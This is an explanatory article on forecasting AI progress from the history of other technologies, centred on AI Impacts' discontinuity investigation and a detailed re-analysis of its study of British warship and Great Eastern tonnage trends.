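# Forecasting AI from historical technology trends: extrapolation, the AI Impacts ship-size study, and the choice of trends

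## What does it mean to forecast AI from the history of other technologies?

Technology forecasting means estimating what machines will be able to do, and by when. Much of it relies on trend extrapolation, which means finding a pattern in the past values of some quantity and continuing it. This method is hard to apply to artificial intelligence (AI) because many of the relevant measurements begin only around 2010, and the event that people most want to date, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), has never happened. AGI is roughly a system that can do almost any mental work as well as a person. Records of ships, bridges and explosives run for centuries, so some researchers study how those older technologies progressed and use what they find as evidence about AI.

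AI Impacts, a research project founded by people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, has compiled a large collection of such records. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of warships to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

### Two practices that people confuse

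Continuing a trend in AI's own data is different from using the behaviour of other technologies' trends as evidence about AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contains both practices, in separate sections, which makes it a good example of the difference.

The DeepMind researchers start from an estimate that the computation behind the largest AI training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. They then ask whether that growth can continue until 2030, when it would produce a training run 10,000 times the size of the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023. (At fourfold a year, a 10,000-fold rise takes between six and seven years.) They review a study of four constraints that might limit the growth: electricity, chips, training data, and the minimum time a network needs to process each step. The study found that none of these need stop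 the growth. This method extrapolates AI's own trend and checks its causes, so it doesn't require data on other technologies such as ships.

Elsewhere they ask whether general AI capability might jump without warning. They argue that when thousands of people work on improving something, the work splits into many streams, and a breakthrough in one rarely improves the whole by much. This should hold for any technology under heavy development, so they test it on AI Impacts' historical cases and conclude that large jumps are rare. They then look at AI test scores, citing a study that could predict scores on broad collections of tests to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computation. Both kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, but one could be misleading even if the other is not, because the test scores cover a short period of one technology and the historical cases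 cover other technologies.

These practices can also be combined. The same DeepMind researchers compare AI's fourfold annual growth in training computation with the peak growth rates of three other technologies: 3.3-fold a year for human genome sequencing, twofold for mobile phones and 1.5-fold for solar installations. The fourfold rate describes AI alone, but it seems extraordinary because of the comparison. A reader could take the comparison as a reason to expect a slowdown, or as a sign that AI is a different sort of thing from phones and solar panels. The researchers infer only that someone should check whether the growth can physically continue.

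### The argument from other technologies, step by step

Forecasting AI from the history of other technologies starts with choosing which past technologies to compare it to, a set statisticians call the reference class. AI Impacts assembled its own from around ninety suggestions, which it gathered by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering payment, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. Because it was looking for jumps, it describes the frequencies of jumps it found as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

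A technology has no single rate of progress, so someone has to pick a metric, the quantity that a trend tracks. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* shows how wide the choice is with the example of the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton. One could track the cotton each worker gins per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, the number of gins in use, or the injuries they cause. A new design might greatly change one of these and barely affect another. AI Impacts ruled out metrics far from anything people care about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because with enough effort one can always construct some quantity that jumps. The choice among the remaining metrics depended a good deal on what data were available.

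For many metrics, analysts care about the best performance so far, so they keep only the record series, meaning the data points that exceed every earlier one. If shipyards launch vessels of 1,000, 1,400, 1,200 and 1,500 tons in that order, the analyst leaves out the third.

The forecaster uses the measurements to derive either a typical pattern, such as steady percentage growth, or a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class. AI Impacts counted discontinuities, meaning progress that arrived at least ten years earlier than the past rate implied. A base rate also needs a denominator, and the numbers of discontinuities per technology, per year and per new record are very different. For forecasting AI in the coming decade, the yearly figure is more useful than the share of technologies that ever had a discontinuity.

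Then the forecaster assumes that AI belongs with the technologies on the list. Calculation alone can't justify this assumption, and people dispute it more than any other step. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) says that AI may follow the pattern of steam engines, electricity and computing, or may break with it because AI systems could improve themselves in a feedback loop.

The last step is to adjust for evidence specific to AI, which can raise or lower the baseline that AI Impacts takes from the historical frequency. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives an example. Some people expect a jump because an AI system is easy to copy, so one success could quickly become a huge number of machine minds. AI Impacts replies that nearly every product takes great effort to design and much less to duplicate. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers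 at once, but on each of them it replaces a slightly worse audio player. If easy copying caused jumps, they would be common in the historical record.

The reply assumes that a feature of AI should change the estimate only if past technologies lacked it, or if those that had it behaved differently from the rest. This rule makes it hard to argue that AI is unique, and it is fair only to the extent that the older technologies had the feature to a comparable degree. An audio player, for example, is a weak comparison for a researcher that can be copied. AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a jump convincing, but called the question open.

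### The outside view and the inside view

This argument combines what psychologists call the outside view and the inside view. An outside-view forecast is based on the record of similar cases, and an inside-view forecast on the causes at work in the case itself. In an example from LessWrong's *Inside outside view*, a worker who thinks she can finish a fifth of a project each day expects to need five days, which is the inside view. If she recalls that she finished all her previous projects just before the deadline, and this deadline is thirty days away, the outside view gives thirty days. An early use of the terms is in Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), which attributes over-optimistic forecasts to people's habit of treating each problem as unique.

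Kahneman has the forecaster start with a baseline and then adjust it for the particulars, as in AI Impacts' scheme. In an extract in McKinsey Quarterly, he asks the reader to guess a woman's height from the average for women in her city, and then to raise the guess on learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team. He adds the condition that the forecaster must have chosen the reference class properly.

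Planners of roads and railways have a formal procedure for forecasting from past cases. Bent Flyvbjerg's *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) explains how they compare a new project with the statistical distribution of outcomes from similar finished ones, and reports that this has proved more accurate than conventional forecasting. The method carries over only partly to AI, because planners can look up many completed railways but there are no completed AGIs to look up. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), also by Flyvbjerg, acknowledges that choosing a class of comparable cases is harder when precedents are scarce. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) adds that forecasting from past cases, or taking the "outside view", may miss extreme outcomes that lie beyond all precedent. This is a minor limitation for predicting cost overruns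 but a major one for AI, since the people who worry most about AI expect something without precedent.

### Four shapes of growth

To say that a technology ran ahead of its trend, an analyst has to decide what shape the trend had. Four shapes are common. In the formulas below, $x$ is the metric, $x_0$ is its starting value and $t$ is time in years.

Linear growth adds the same amount, $k$, every year:

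$$x(t) = x_0 + kt$$

Exponential growth adds a constant percentage, so the doubling time stays the same, at $\ln 2 / r$:

$$x(t) = x_0 e^{rt}$$

Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date $T$. In its simplest form:

$$x(t) = \frac{x_0}{1 - t/T}$$

Logistic growth, the S-shaped curve, is nearly exponential while $x$ is small and then slows towards a ceiling $L$:

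$$x(t) = \frac{L}{1 + (L/x_0 - 1)e^{-rt}}$$

No real quantity becomes infinite, so extrapolating a hyperbolic fit means predicting that growth will speed up until something outside the formula stops it.

Suppose an engineer measures a machine's output, to the nearest unit, as 100 at the start, 105 after one year and 110 or 111 after two. Each curve in the table starts at 100 and at first rises by 5 units a year. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in year 20, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 400.

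| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 2 | 110 | 111 | 111 | 110 |
| 5 | 125 | 128 | 133 | 127 |
| 10 | 150 | 165 | 200 | 157 |
| 15 | 175 | 212 | 400 | 190 |
| 19 | 195 | 259 | 2,000 | 217 |
| 40 | 300 | 739 | no value | 331 |

After two years the engineer cannot tell the curves apart. After five years, a measurement error of a few units would still hide most of the difference. By year 19 the hyperbolic forecast is about ten times the linear one. The logistic curve stays below the exponential throughout, but by less than two units for the first five years, so the ceiling is hard to detect from early data.

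The choice of trend shape also determines what counts as a jump. Suppose a new machine reaches 200 units in year 10. The linear trend reaches that output in year 20, so the machine is ten years early, which meets AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity. The machine is about four years early on the exponential trend and exactly on time on the hyperbolic trend. AI Impacts assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly follow something else, and leans towards exponential in doubtful cases. A hyperbolic curve poses the most difficulty for this approach in its study of warships.

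A shape is easier to believe when someone can name a mechanism that would produce it. For hyperbolic growth in AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* takes one from economics. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software, running on a fixed stock of computers $c$. If $A$ is the efficiency of the software, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \lambda - \beta + 1$$

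where $\theta$ is a constant, $\lambda$ measures the returns to extra research effort and $\beta$ measures how fast further improvements get harder to find. With $\gamma = 1$ the growth is exponential. It turns hyperbolic when $\gamma$ exceeds 1, which happens when $\lambda/\beta$ does. For computer chess, the field with the best data, economists estimated that ratio at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In several other fields the median estimate came out above 1, though not by a statistically significant margin. The model also leaves out experiments, which need computers as well as ideas, and that omission makes it too optimistic about growth.

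### Why it matters whether progress is sudden

AI Impacts studied the history of technology because people who think about AI disagreed over whether it would arrive gradually or in a leap, and because plans depend on the answer. AI Impacts argued that if advanced AI comes with a large discontinuity, it is more likely to shift power on a large scale, to come sooner than predicted, and to be surprising, disruptive and dangerous. One party might gain a decisive advantage over all others, which arguably requires a leap of some kind. If progress comes in leaps, it also makes more sense to research how to prepare or get a warning than to work out when present trends will reach human level.

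Katja Grace, who led the investigation, observed in *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (2015) that a forecaster can learn a great deal from measures of AI's current progress if AI will arrive through the continuation of existing processes, but much less if progress will be abrupt. The record of other technologies therefore helps a forecaster judge how far to trust an extrapolation of AI's own progress.

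AI companies reason in the same way about safety. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected AGI to arrive in a single discontinuous moment, so it treated its early systems with outsized caution and at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to release the current one and learn from it. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, disputes this account of the GPT-2 decision, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI* (2025). A belief in smooth progress is also convenient for a company that sells access to its models, which is a reason to want evidence for it from other sources.

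*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, DeepMind's safety plan, also assumes a kind of smoothness, namely that AI capability will not jump relative to the computation, data and research effort that go into it. It does not assume smooth progress over calendar time, because AI systems that do research could multiply the research effort. AI Impacts measured discontinuities in calendar years, so its record supports DeepMind's assumption only indirectly. A jump in calendar time can result from a sudden increase in spending, and steady progress from year to year can hide a jump in what each unit of effort achieved.

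In early 2015 the collection was still small, and Grace's leading example was explosives. The weight of explosive needed to destroy one tree stump in the year 800 could destroy a little more than three in the 1930s, and about nine thousand a decade later, once nuclear weapons existed. She estimated that this jump equaled about 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, measured in doublings. On a linear scale, counting the number of stumps destroyed, it equals millions of years. The second case was high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance at temperatures physicists had thought too warm.

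To find more examples of abrupt technological progress, AI Impacts (2015) offered bounties of $50 to $500 for each good one. Entrants only had to email a paragraph with sources. An ideal example showed more than twenty times the normal annual progress in under a year, on a metric broad enough to matter. The group guessed that it would pay about $500 for another example as good as nuclear weapons. The offer drew a backlog of entries and some press coverage, including *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015), and closed in November 2016.

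## What did AI Impacts find when it measured the growth of ships?

Navies recorded the size of their ships for centuries, so their records offer a long test of whether technology usually progresses smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) is one of the case studies in the investigation of 38 trends. It covers the largest warships of Britain's Royal Navy from 1637 to 1876, plus one civilian liner, the Great Eastern of 1858. If ships normally grew by a steady percentage, several of the warships were decades ahead of the trend and the liner was about four hundred years ahead. Nearly all of these jumps disappear when measured against another curve that fits the warship data better.

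### How to measure a jump in years

AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity in years. It divides the progress since the last record by the past yearly rate to find how long that progress would normally take, then subtracts the years that passed. In its example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and the trend has been two units a year. A new machine reaches 800 units. The extra 200 units would normally take 100 years but took five, so the machine is 95 years early.

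For a linear trend that rises by $k$ units a year, the size of the discontinuity $D$ is

$$D = \frac{x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{last}}}{k} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

where $x$ is the metric and $t$ is the year. For an exponential trend, progress means percentage growth, so the formula uses logarithms:

$$D = \frac{\ln(x_{\text{new}}/x_{\text{last}})}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}}), \qquad r = \frac{\ln(x_{\text{last}}/x_{\text{first}})}{t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{first}}}$$

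AI Impacts calculates the growth rate $r$ as an average between two points, the last record and an earlier one that the researcher picks as the start of the trend, rather than fitting a line through all the data. Its researchers judge by eye where a trend starts and what shape it has, and they reconsider both at each new record. If growth seems to have moved to a faster mode, they generally start a new trend at the third point.

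AI Impacts used 1637 as the starting point for every warship trend. It therefore judged a ship of 1860 against a growth rate calculated from only two ships, the Sovereign of the Seas of 1637 and the record holder just before the 1860 ship. The ships in between affected only whether the trend was treated as linear or exponential. If the Sovereign of the Seas was unusually large for its day, the calculated average growth rate is too low and every later jump appears too big.

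### Two centuries of British warships

Navies had a lasting reason to build large ships. AI Impacts explains that in the age of sail, two fleets formed lines and fired at each other until one side surrendered. A larger ship was harder to sink and carried more guns. The study covers the largest class, the first-rates. The incentive remained after armor plate arrived, because only big ships could carry the heavy guns needed to pierce it, although tight budgets sometimes kept navies from building ships as large as was technically possible.

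The data come from a table compiled by two Wikipedia contributors, which AI Impacts spot-checked but did not vet thoroughly. The record series for tonnage contains 25 ships, starting with the Sovereign of the Seas at 1,522 tons and ending with HMS Inflexible at 8,946 tons. The series includes different kinds of ships. The wooden ones carried between 90 and 131 guns, whereas HMS Warrior, the iron ship of 1860, carried 40.

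"Tonnage" here means builder's old measurement, a formula that the English used from about 1650 until 1849 to estimate how much cargo a ship could hold. The unit goes back to a medieval tax on wine, which Edward III levied by the cask, or "tun". Roger Burns, in *What is ‘Tonnage’ When Applied to Ships?*, writes out the formula. With the length $L$ and the beam $B$ (the greatest width) in feet, it is

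$$\text{tonnage} = \frac{\left(L - \tfrac{3}{5}B\right) \times B \times \tfrac{B}{2}}{94}$$

The tonnage formula uses half of a ship's beam (its width) in place of its depth. The Great Eastern was 692 feet long and 82 feet wide, so the formula gives a tonnage of 22,990.

A formula based on length and width can produce a false jump when ships' proportions change. Steamships were longer for their width than sailing ships, and they gave up a good deal of space to boilers and machinery. AI Impacts notes that the formula seems less accurate after 1860, when the largest jump among the warships occurs. It therefore repeated the analysis with displacement, the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship.

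Tonnage and displacement can rank two ships differently. The liner Great Britain, launched in 1843, had a tonnage of 3,443, compared with 3,104 for HMS Queen, the largest warship by tonnage in the series at that date. But the Queen displaced 5,100 tons and the liner only 3,674. Agreement between the two measures therefore provides some evidence, though it is weaker because both sets of figures come from the same Wikipedia table and some of the displacement figures are estimates.

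Even the tonnage of a single ship is uncertain. The series lists Warrior at 6,039 tons, but applying the formula to its overall length of 420 feet and beam of 58 feet gives 6,893. The formula uses the length between the posts at either end of the hull, which is shorter than the overall length, and this probably explains part of the gap. The higher figure would raise Warrior's jump from 77 years to 106 and make it a large discontinuity. AI Impacts calculated the tonnage of the Great Eastern from its overall length, which probably slightly overstates its size relative to the warships.

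### The warships that came early

The table below shows every discontinuity that AI Impacts reports for warships, with one date and one name corrected. A dash means it reports none for that ship on that measure.

| Year | Ship | Tonnage | Years early | Displacement (tons) | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1701 | Royal Sovereign | 1,883 | 11 | – | – |
| 1756 | Royal George | 2,047 | 13 | – | – |
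| 1762 | Britannia | 2,116 | 10 | – | – |
| 1795 | Ville de Paris | 2,351 | 31 | – | – |
| 1804 | Hibernia | 2,530 | 25 | 4,200 | 17 |
| 1839 | Queen | 3,104 | 41 | 5,100 | 35 |
| 1852 | Duke of Wellington | 3,759 | 41 | 5,829 | 25 |
| 1859 | Victoria | 4,116 | 12 | – | – |
| 1860 | Howe | – | – | 7,000 | 30 |
| 1860 | Warrior | 6,039 | 77 | 9,180 | 59 |
| 1863 | Minotaur | 6,643 | 13 | 10,690 | 23 |
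| 1876 | Inflexible | 8,946 | 33 | – | – |

The calculation for Warrior works as follows. The previous record was Howe's 4,236 tons. Growth from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 4,236 in 1860 is 0.46% a year. Warrior was 43% larger than Howe, an increase that would take 77 years at that rate. Both ships date from 1860, so there are no elapsed years to subtract.

The slow growth rate makes the ten-year threshold easy to reach. If ships grow by 0.4 to 0.5% a year, a ship only 4 or 5% larger than another ship of the same year is ten years early, though few people would call that a technological leap. To address this, AI Impacts had a researcher judge whether each discontinuity clearly departed from an established trend, and it calls those that did "robust". On both measures, Warrior's jump was the only warship discontinuity to pass, and the researcher remarked that it was small.

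Of the 23 ships with enough predecessors to allow a measurement, ten beat the tonnage trend by more than a decade. The assumed trend was probably too slow for most of the period, since the Royal Navy is unlikely to have had a breakthrough every eighteen years or so. The average since 1637 includes the slow growth of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, so it lags when growth speeds up. Record tonnage grew by about 1.5% a year between 1839 and Howe in 1860. Measured against that rate, Warrior was about 24 years early instead of 77.

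AI Impacts subtracts the time elapsed since the previous record, so that a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress at once does not count as a discontinuity. Another weakness of the method is that even a trivial record restarts the count. The Royal William of 1719 measured 1,918 tons, and HMS Victory beat it by three tons in 1737. When the Royal George arrived in 1756 at 2,047 tons, the calculation began from 1737 and put it 13 years ahead of the trend. Without the Victory, the calculation would begin from 1719 and put the Royal George about ten years behind the trend, which shows that its apparent jump was the Navy catching up after a long lull.

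The published study also has some inconsistencies, most of which a recalculation can resolve:

- The text counts ten tonnage discontinuities, but the summary and the table have eleven. The odd one is the Britannia of 1762. Its unrounded figure is 9.6 years, so ten is the correct count under the ten-year rule.
- The table puts Inflexible in 1867, although the series runs to 1876. The ship's 33-year figure comes out only if the year is 1876. With 1867 it would be 42 years.
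- The Victoria appears under 1859 for tonnage and 1860 for displacement. In the underlying data the 7,000-ton ship of 1860 is Howe.
- The summary counts six discontinuities in displacement, but the underlying data include a seventh above the threshold, Inflexible, at 14 years.

AI Impacts switched from a linear to an exponential trend after 1804 for tonnage, but after 1795 for displacement. The earlier switch affects one ship, the Hibernia of 1804, whose displacement was 17 years ahead of the exponential trend and would have been 25 years ahead of the linear one. AI Impacts still calculated the exponential growth rate from 1637 onward, not from either of these dates.

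None of these corrections changes the general result. There is a more serious doubt about the tonnage of Inflexible, which was missing from the Wikipedia table. The researchers calculated it using the ship's overall length of 344 feet. Using 320 feet, which is closer to what the formula calls for, gives 8,228 tons and reduces the jump from 33 years to 20.

### The Great Eastern

The largest discontinuity in the study came from the Great Eastern, a ship outside the naval series. Launched in 1858, it could carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refueling, and AI Impacts describes it as about six times larger by volume than any other ship of its time. It measured 22,990 tons, while the largest warship before it, HMS Marlborough of 1855, measured 3,853 tons. At the average growth rate since 1637, 0.43% a year, ships would have needed 419 years to grow that much. The Great Eastern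 came three years after the Marlborough, so the discontinuity is 416 years. By displacement, with 32,160 tons against 6,065 and growth of 0.41% a year, it is 407 years.

AI Impacts had no long series for ships in general, so it used the naval one as a stand-in. It's fair to object that a passenger liner should be compared with other liners. AI Impacts replies that the record for all ships can never be lower than the record for warships, because a warship is a ship. The two records nearly coincided in 1855, when the largest ship in the world was a liner, the RMS Persia, at 3,996 tons, only about 4% more than the Marlborough. Since the general record started no lower than the naval one and ended at about the same level, it cannot have grown much faster, and a series of all ships would not make the Great Eastern look much less exceptional.

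This is a good argument about the average growth rate up to 1855, but it doesn't show whether growth was steady or sped up towards the end of that period. It also depends on no one having launched a much larger civilian ship between 1855 and 1858, and AI Impacts knew of none.

Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* instead measures how long the Great Eastern kept its record for length. No ship exceeded its 211 meters (about 692 feet) until the RMS Oceanic in 1899, a discontinuity of 41 years. AI Impacts notes that a ship with greater gross tonnage, a later measure of enclosed volume, appeared in 1901, and one with room for more passengers in 1913. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size*, an enthusiasts' comparison of famous ships, lists two later ships that were still smaller than the Great Eastern, which had 18,915 gross tons. The City of Paris of 1889 was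 560 feet long with 10,499 gross tons, and the Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse of 1897 was 655 feet long with 14,349.

AI Impacts got 416 years by comparing the ship with the past rate of growth, while Sempere got 41 years by measuring how long later builders took to catch up. The two numbers would be about the same if ships had kept growing at the old rate. They differ by a factor of ten because ships grew much faster after 1858.

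Sempere measured length and AI Impacts measured something closer to volume, but this difference explains little of the gap if the trend is exponential and ships keep their proportions. The Great Eastern was only about 1.7 times as long as the Persia and 1.8 times as wide. Since tonnage depends on length and on the square of the width, its tonnage was almost six times as large. The jump in length is therefore smaller than the jump in tonnage, but past growth in length was also slower by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

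Sempere cautions that someone suggested the Great Eastern to him because it was surprising, so it is weak evidence of how often such jumps occur. He also had to choose when to start the series, and he left out the ships of antiquity, including the Thalamegos, which was about 115 meters long in 200 BCE. He writes that no ship in Europe was longer than the Thalamegos until the Great Eastern, which is slightly wrong, since the earlier Persia was 121 meters long. A series that began with the Thalamegos would still have shown almost no progress in length for two thousand years, and almost any large Victorian ship would have looked like a huge discontinuity.

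### What caused the jumps?

New technology explains only some of the early arrivals. AI Impacts found nothing dramatically new about the Ville de Paris, the Hibernia or the Queen. Their jumps in tonnage, equal to between 25 and 41 years of progress at the previous rate, seem to have come from ordinary design decisions.

The Duke of Wellington was the Navy's first steam-powered ship of the line. The Navy had used steam in smaller vessels for three decades, but paddle-boxes on a large warship would have displaced too many guns. The screw propeller solved this problem in the 1840s. In January 1852 the builders cut the half-finished ship in two places and lengthened it by 30 feet to make room for its engine. The growth in size was therefore partly a side effect of the switch to steam.

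Iron is the likely cause of Warrior's jump in size. Britain built the ship in answer to the Gloire, an armored ship with a wooden hull that France had launched in 1859. Warrior and its sister ship were the first armored warships with iron hulls. The wooden frigates Mersey and Orlando, both launched in 1858, suggest why this mattered. They were 335 feet long, and the strain on their hulls opened the seams. The Orlando showed signs of structural failure after a voyage to the United States in 1863. Wooden ships had come close to a size limit, and iron allowed builders to exceed it. AI Impacts considers it plausible that this innovation was important enough to produce an immediate jump in size.

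Iron also made the Great Eastern possible. The ship had a double hull, watertight compartments and long internal bulkheads for strength. But iron alone cannot explain its size, because the Persia was also made of iron and was hardly larger than a wooden warship. AI Impacts says it does not know why the Great Eastern was so exceptional, but it points to the ship's two engineers, Isambard Kingdom Brunel and John Scott Russell. Russell also argued within the Navy for iron warships, and some people credit him with the design of Warrior, so the two largest jumps in the study may not be independent.

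The other likely cause was bad business judgment. The owners expected the ship's first American voyage to bring in $700,000, but it brought in $120,000 and had $72,000 in overhead. The company also owed $5,000 a day in interest. Sempere suggests the ship may show that one person who explores, or who ignores economic incentives, can produce a fair-sized discontinuity.

If that is right, the Great Eastern shows that engineers could build larger ships than were profitable. They knew how to build a ship of that size by the 1850s, and later builders presumably could have used that knowledge. Those builders took four decades to match the ship, probably because they had no commercial reason to do so sooner. A jump in the record for the largest ship may therefore come from either better engineering or greater willingness to spend.

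### A curve on which most jumps disappear

AI Impacts also tried a hyperbolic curve. If one plots 1 divided by the cube of tonnage against the year, the points for the warships fall roughly along a straight line. As a formula, with $x$ for tonnage and $y$ for the year,

$$\frac{1}{x^3} = cy + d$$

where $c$ is a negative constant and $d$ a positive one. As the right-hand side falls towards zero, tonnage grows without limit, and on this fit it becomes infinite in about 1869.

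Differentiating the formula shows what it implies about growth:

$$\frac{1}{x}\frac{dx}{dy} = -\frac{c}{3}\,x^3$$

The percentage growth rate is proportional to the cube of the ship's size, so it increases eightfold each time size doubles. If we fit $c$ to the records of 1637 and 1855, growth is about 0.14% a year at the size of the Sovereign of the Seas, 1.2% at the size of the Queen and 9% at the size of Warrior.

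The growth in the size of real ships accelerated in roughly this way. Record tonnage took 202 years to double from its 1637 level, then 24 years to double again. The table below compares the record with an exponential and a hyperbolic curve, both drawn through the records of 1637 and 1855.

| Year | Actual record | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1701 | 1,883 | 2,000 | 1,690 |
| 1756 | 2,047 | 2,530 | 1,930 |
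| 1804 | 2,530 | 3,100 | 2,320 |
| 1839 | 3,104 | 3,600 | 3,000 |
| 1855 | 3,853 | 3,850 | 3,850 |
| 1860 | 6,039 | 3,940 | 4,450 |
| 1863 | 6,643 | 3,990 | 5,060 |
| 1876 | 8,946 | 4,210 | no value |

The exponential curve is more than 20% too high in 1756 and 1804, and far too low after 1855. The hyperbolic curve stays within about 10% of the record until 1855. After that it is also too low, but by less, until it no longer gives a value.

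AI Impacts found no warship that was ten or more years ahead of the hyperbolic curve. The largest jump it reports is nine years, for Warrior. A recalculation gives seven years for Warrior and eight for the Queen, so no warship reaches ten years by either calculation. The Great Eastern remains a discontinuity, but of only 11 years in tonnage and 13 in displacement.

Part of this result follows from the formula itself. The hyperbolic trend reaches infinite ship size in 1869, so a ship built in 1860 can be at most about nine years early, whatever its size. The Great Eastern, from 1858, was 11 years early, the most possible for a ship of that year. AI Impacts points this out and says that the lack of jumps near 1869 is unsurprising. Earlier ships provide a fairer test because that date was still decades away. The Ville de Paris, from 1795, was 31 years early on the linear trend and about seven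 years early on the hyperbolic one.

Whether the jumps disappear also depends on the exponent. In the simplest hyperbola, 1 divided by tonnage falls in a straight line, without the cube. On that curve, Warrior is still about 37 years early, the Queen is 26 years early, and tonnage becomes infinite in about 1985. The jumps disappear only with a steeper curve, and the cube is justified by its fit to these particular data. AI Impacts offers no mechanism that would produce it. It writes that it does not know why this trend in particular would be hyperbolic, since it understands exponential growth to be much more common in technology.

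The date at which the cubic formula predicted infinitely large ships was also unstable at first. Applied in 1701, the formula would have given a date of about 1773, and with the data available in 1756, about 1839. From 1786 onwards the date was somewhat more stable, staying between 1850 and 1875. By then a naval planner could have learned from the forecast that growth was speeding up, even though the literal prediction was absurd.

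A forecaster in 1855 who extended the exponential trend would have predicted ships the size of the Great Eastern in about 2274. Extending the hyperbolic trend would have given about 1869. Builders first exceeded the Great Eastern's gross tonnage in 1901, with the RMS Celtic, about three decades after the hyperbolic forecast and nearly four centuries before the exponential one. The figure of 416 years is nevertheless based on the exponential trend.

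## How often does a technology jump far ahead of its past trend?

AI Impacts investigated 38 trends, including warship tonnage and displacement, and found 88 discontinuities, but most were small or came in trends too irregular to support a forecast. Only ten events clearly put a technology a century or more ahead of its past trend. About a third of the trends contain at least one such jump. That share is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. The implication for AI depends heavily on whether one counts jumps per year, per new record or per unit of progress.

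| | All | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

There are fewer events than discontinuities because one event can appear in several trends. The Empire State Building was at least ten years ahead of all four trends for the height of structures, so it accounts for four of the 88 discontinuities. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that people can define as many similar trends as they like, which makes the number of events more interesting than the number of discontinuities. AI Impacts counted between five and eight discontinuities in each of the four height trends and 17 in the two warship trends together, so these six trends supply more than 40% of the total.

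### The ten events

| Year | Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The Great Eastern | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
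| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers, and of weapons, across the Atlantic | about 350 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
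| 1987 | The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Warmest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Some of the ten cases are related. Four are records for getting something across the Atlantic, and removing the three Atlantic trends would leave six cases. The Great Eastern also laid the 1866 cable. Grace finds it implausible that the ship caused the cable or the cable caused the ship, though she wonders whether the period was unusually favorable to lone enthusiasts with expensive projects.

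Two of the jumps came with new physics. Nuclear weapons use fission, which physicists had only recently discovered and which releases far more energy per unit of mass than chemical reactions do. The project to build them also cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. In superconductivity, physicists thought the accepted theory, from 1957, ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. A new class of ceramics reached that limit in 1986, and one of them passed 90 kelvin the next year. Grace is unsure whether basic science is especially prone to jumps. She estimates that the twentieth century had roughly seventy discoveries of similar importance. Only these two produced a jump on her list, but many of the others, such as pulsars, gave nobody a new capability.

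Other events on the list owe more to an unusual motive for building something. The Paris Gun shelled Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells rose about 25 miles. The previous jump in the altitude series, a balloon flight in 1803, had reached about four and a half miles. The gun was inaccurate, its payload was small and its barrel wore out quickly. The German army apparently wanted it to frighten Parisians, and Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time without being worth building. The same may be true of the Great Eastern. The George Washington Bridge resulted from both an unusual motive and a new idea. It leads into New York City and became the busiest motor crossing in the world, and its designer relied on an unconfirmed theory that long decks need less stiffening. Its deck was 350 times as long as it was thick, compared with about 60 times for a normal long suspension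 bridge.

### How Grace decided which jumps were robust

Grace judged 14 of the 39 large discontinuities to be robust. A record passes her test only if it exceeds every plausible continuation of the past trend, and a noisy, short or sparse trend has many plausible continuations.

The test removes cases like book production, for which AI Impacts had figures only every fifty or hundred years. With gaps that long, a somewhat noisy trend will sometimes run a century ahead of the best guess by chance, and the series contains four large discontinuities. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each look more than a thousand years early. AI Impacts suspects that it lacks data on the machines in between.

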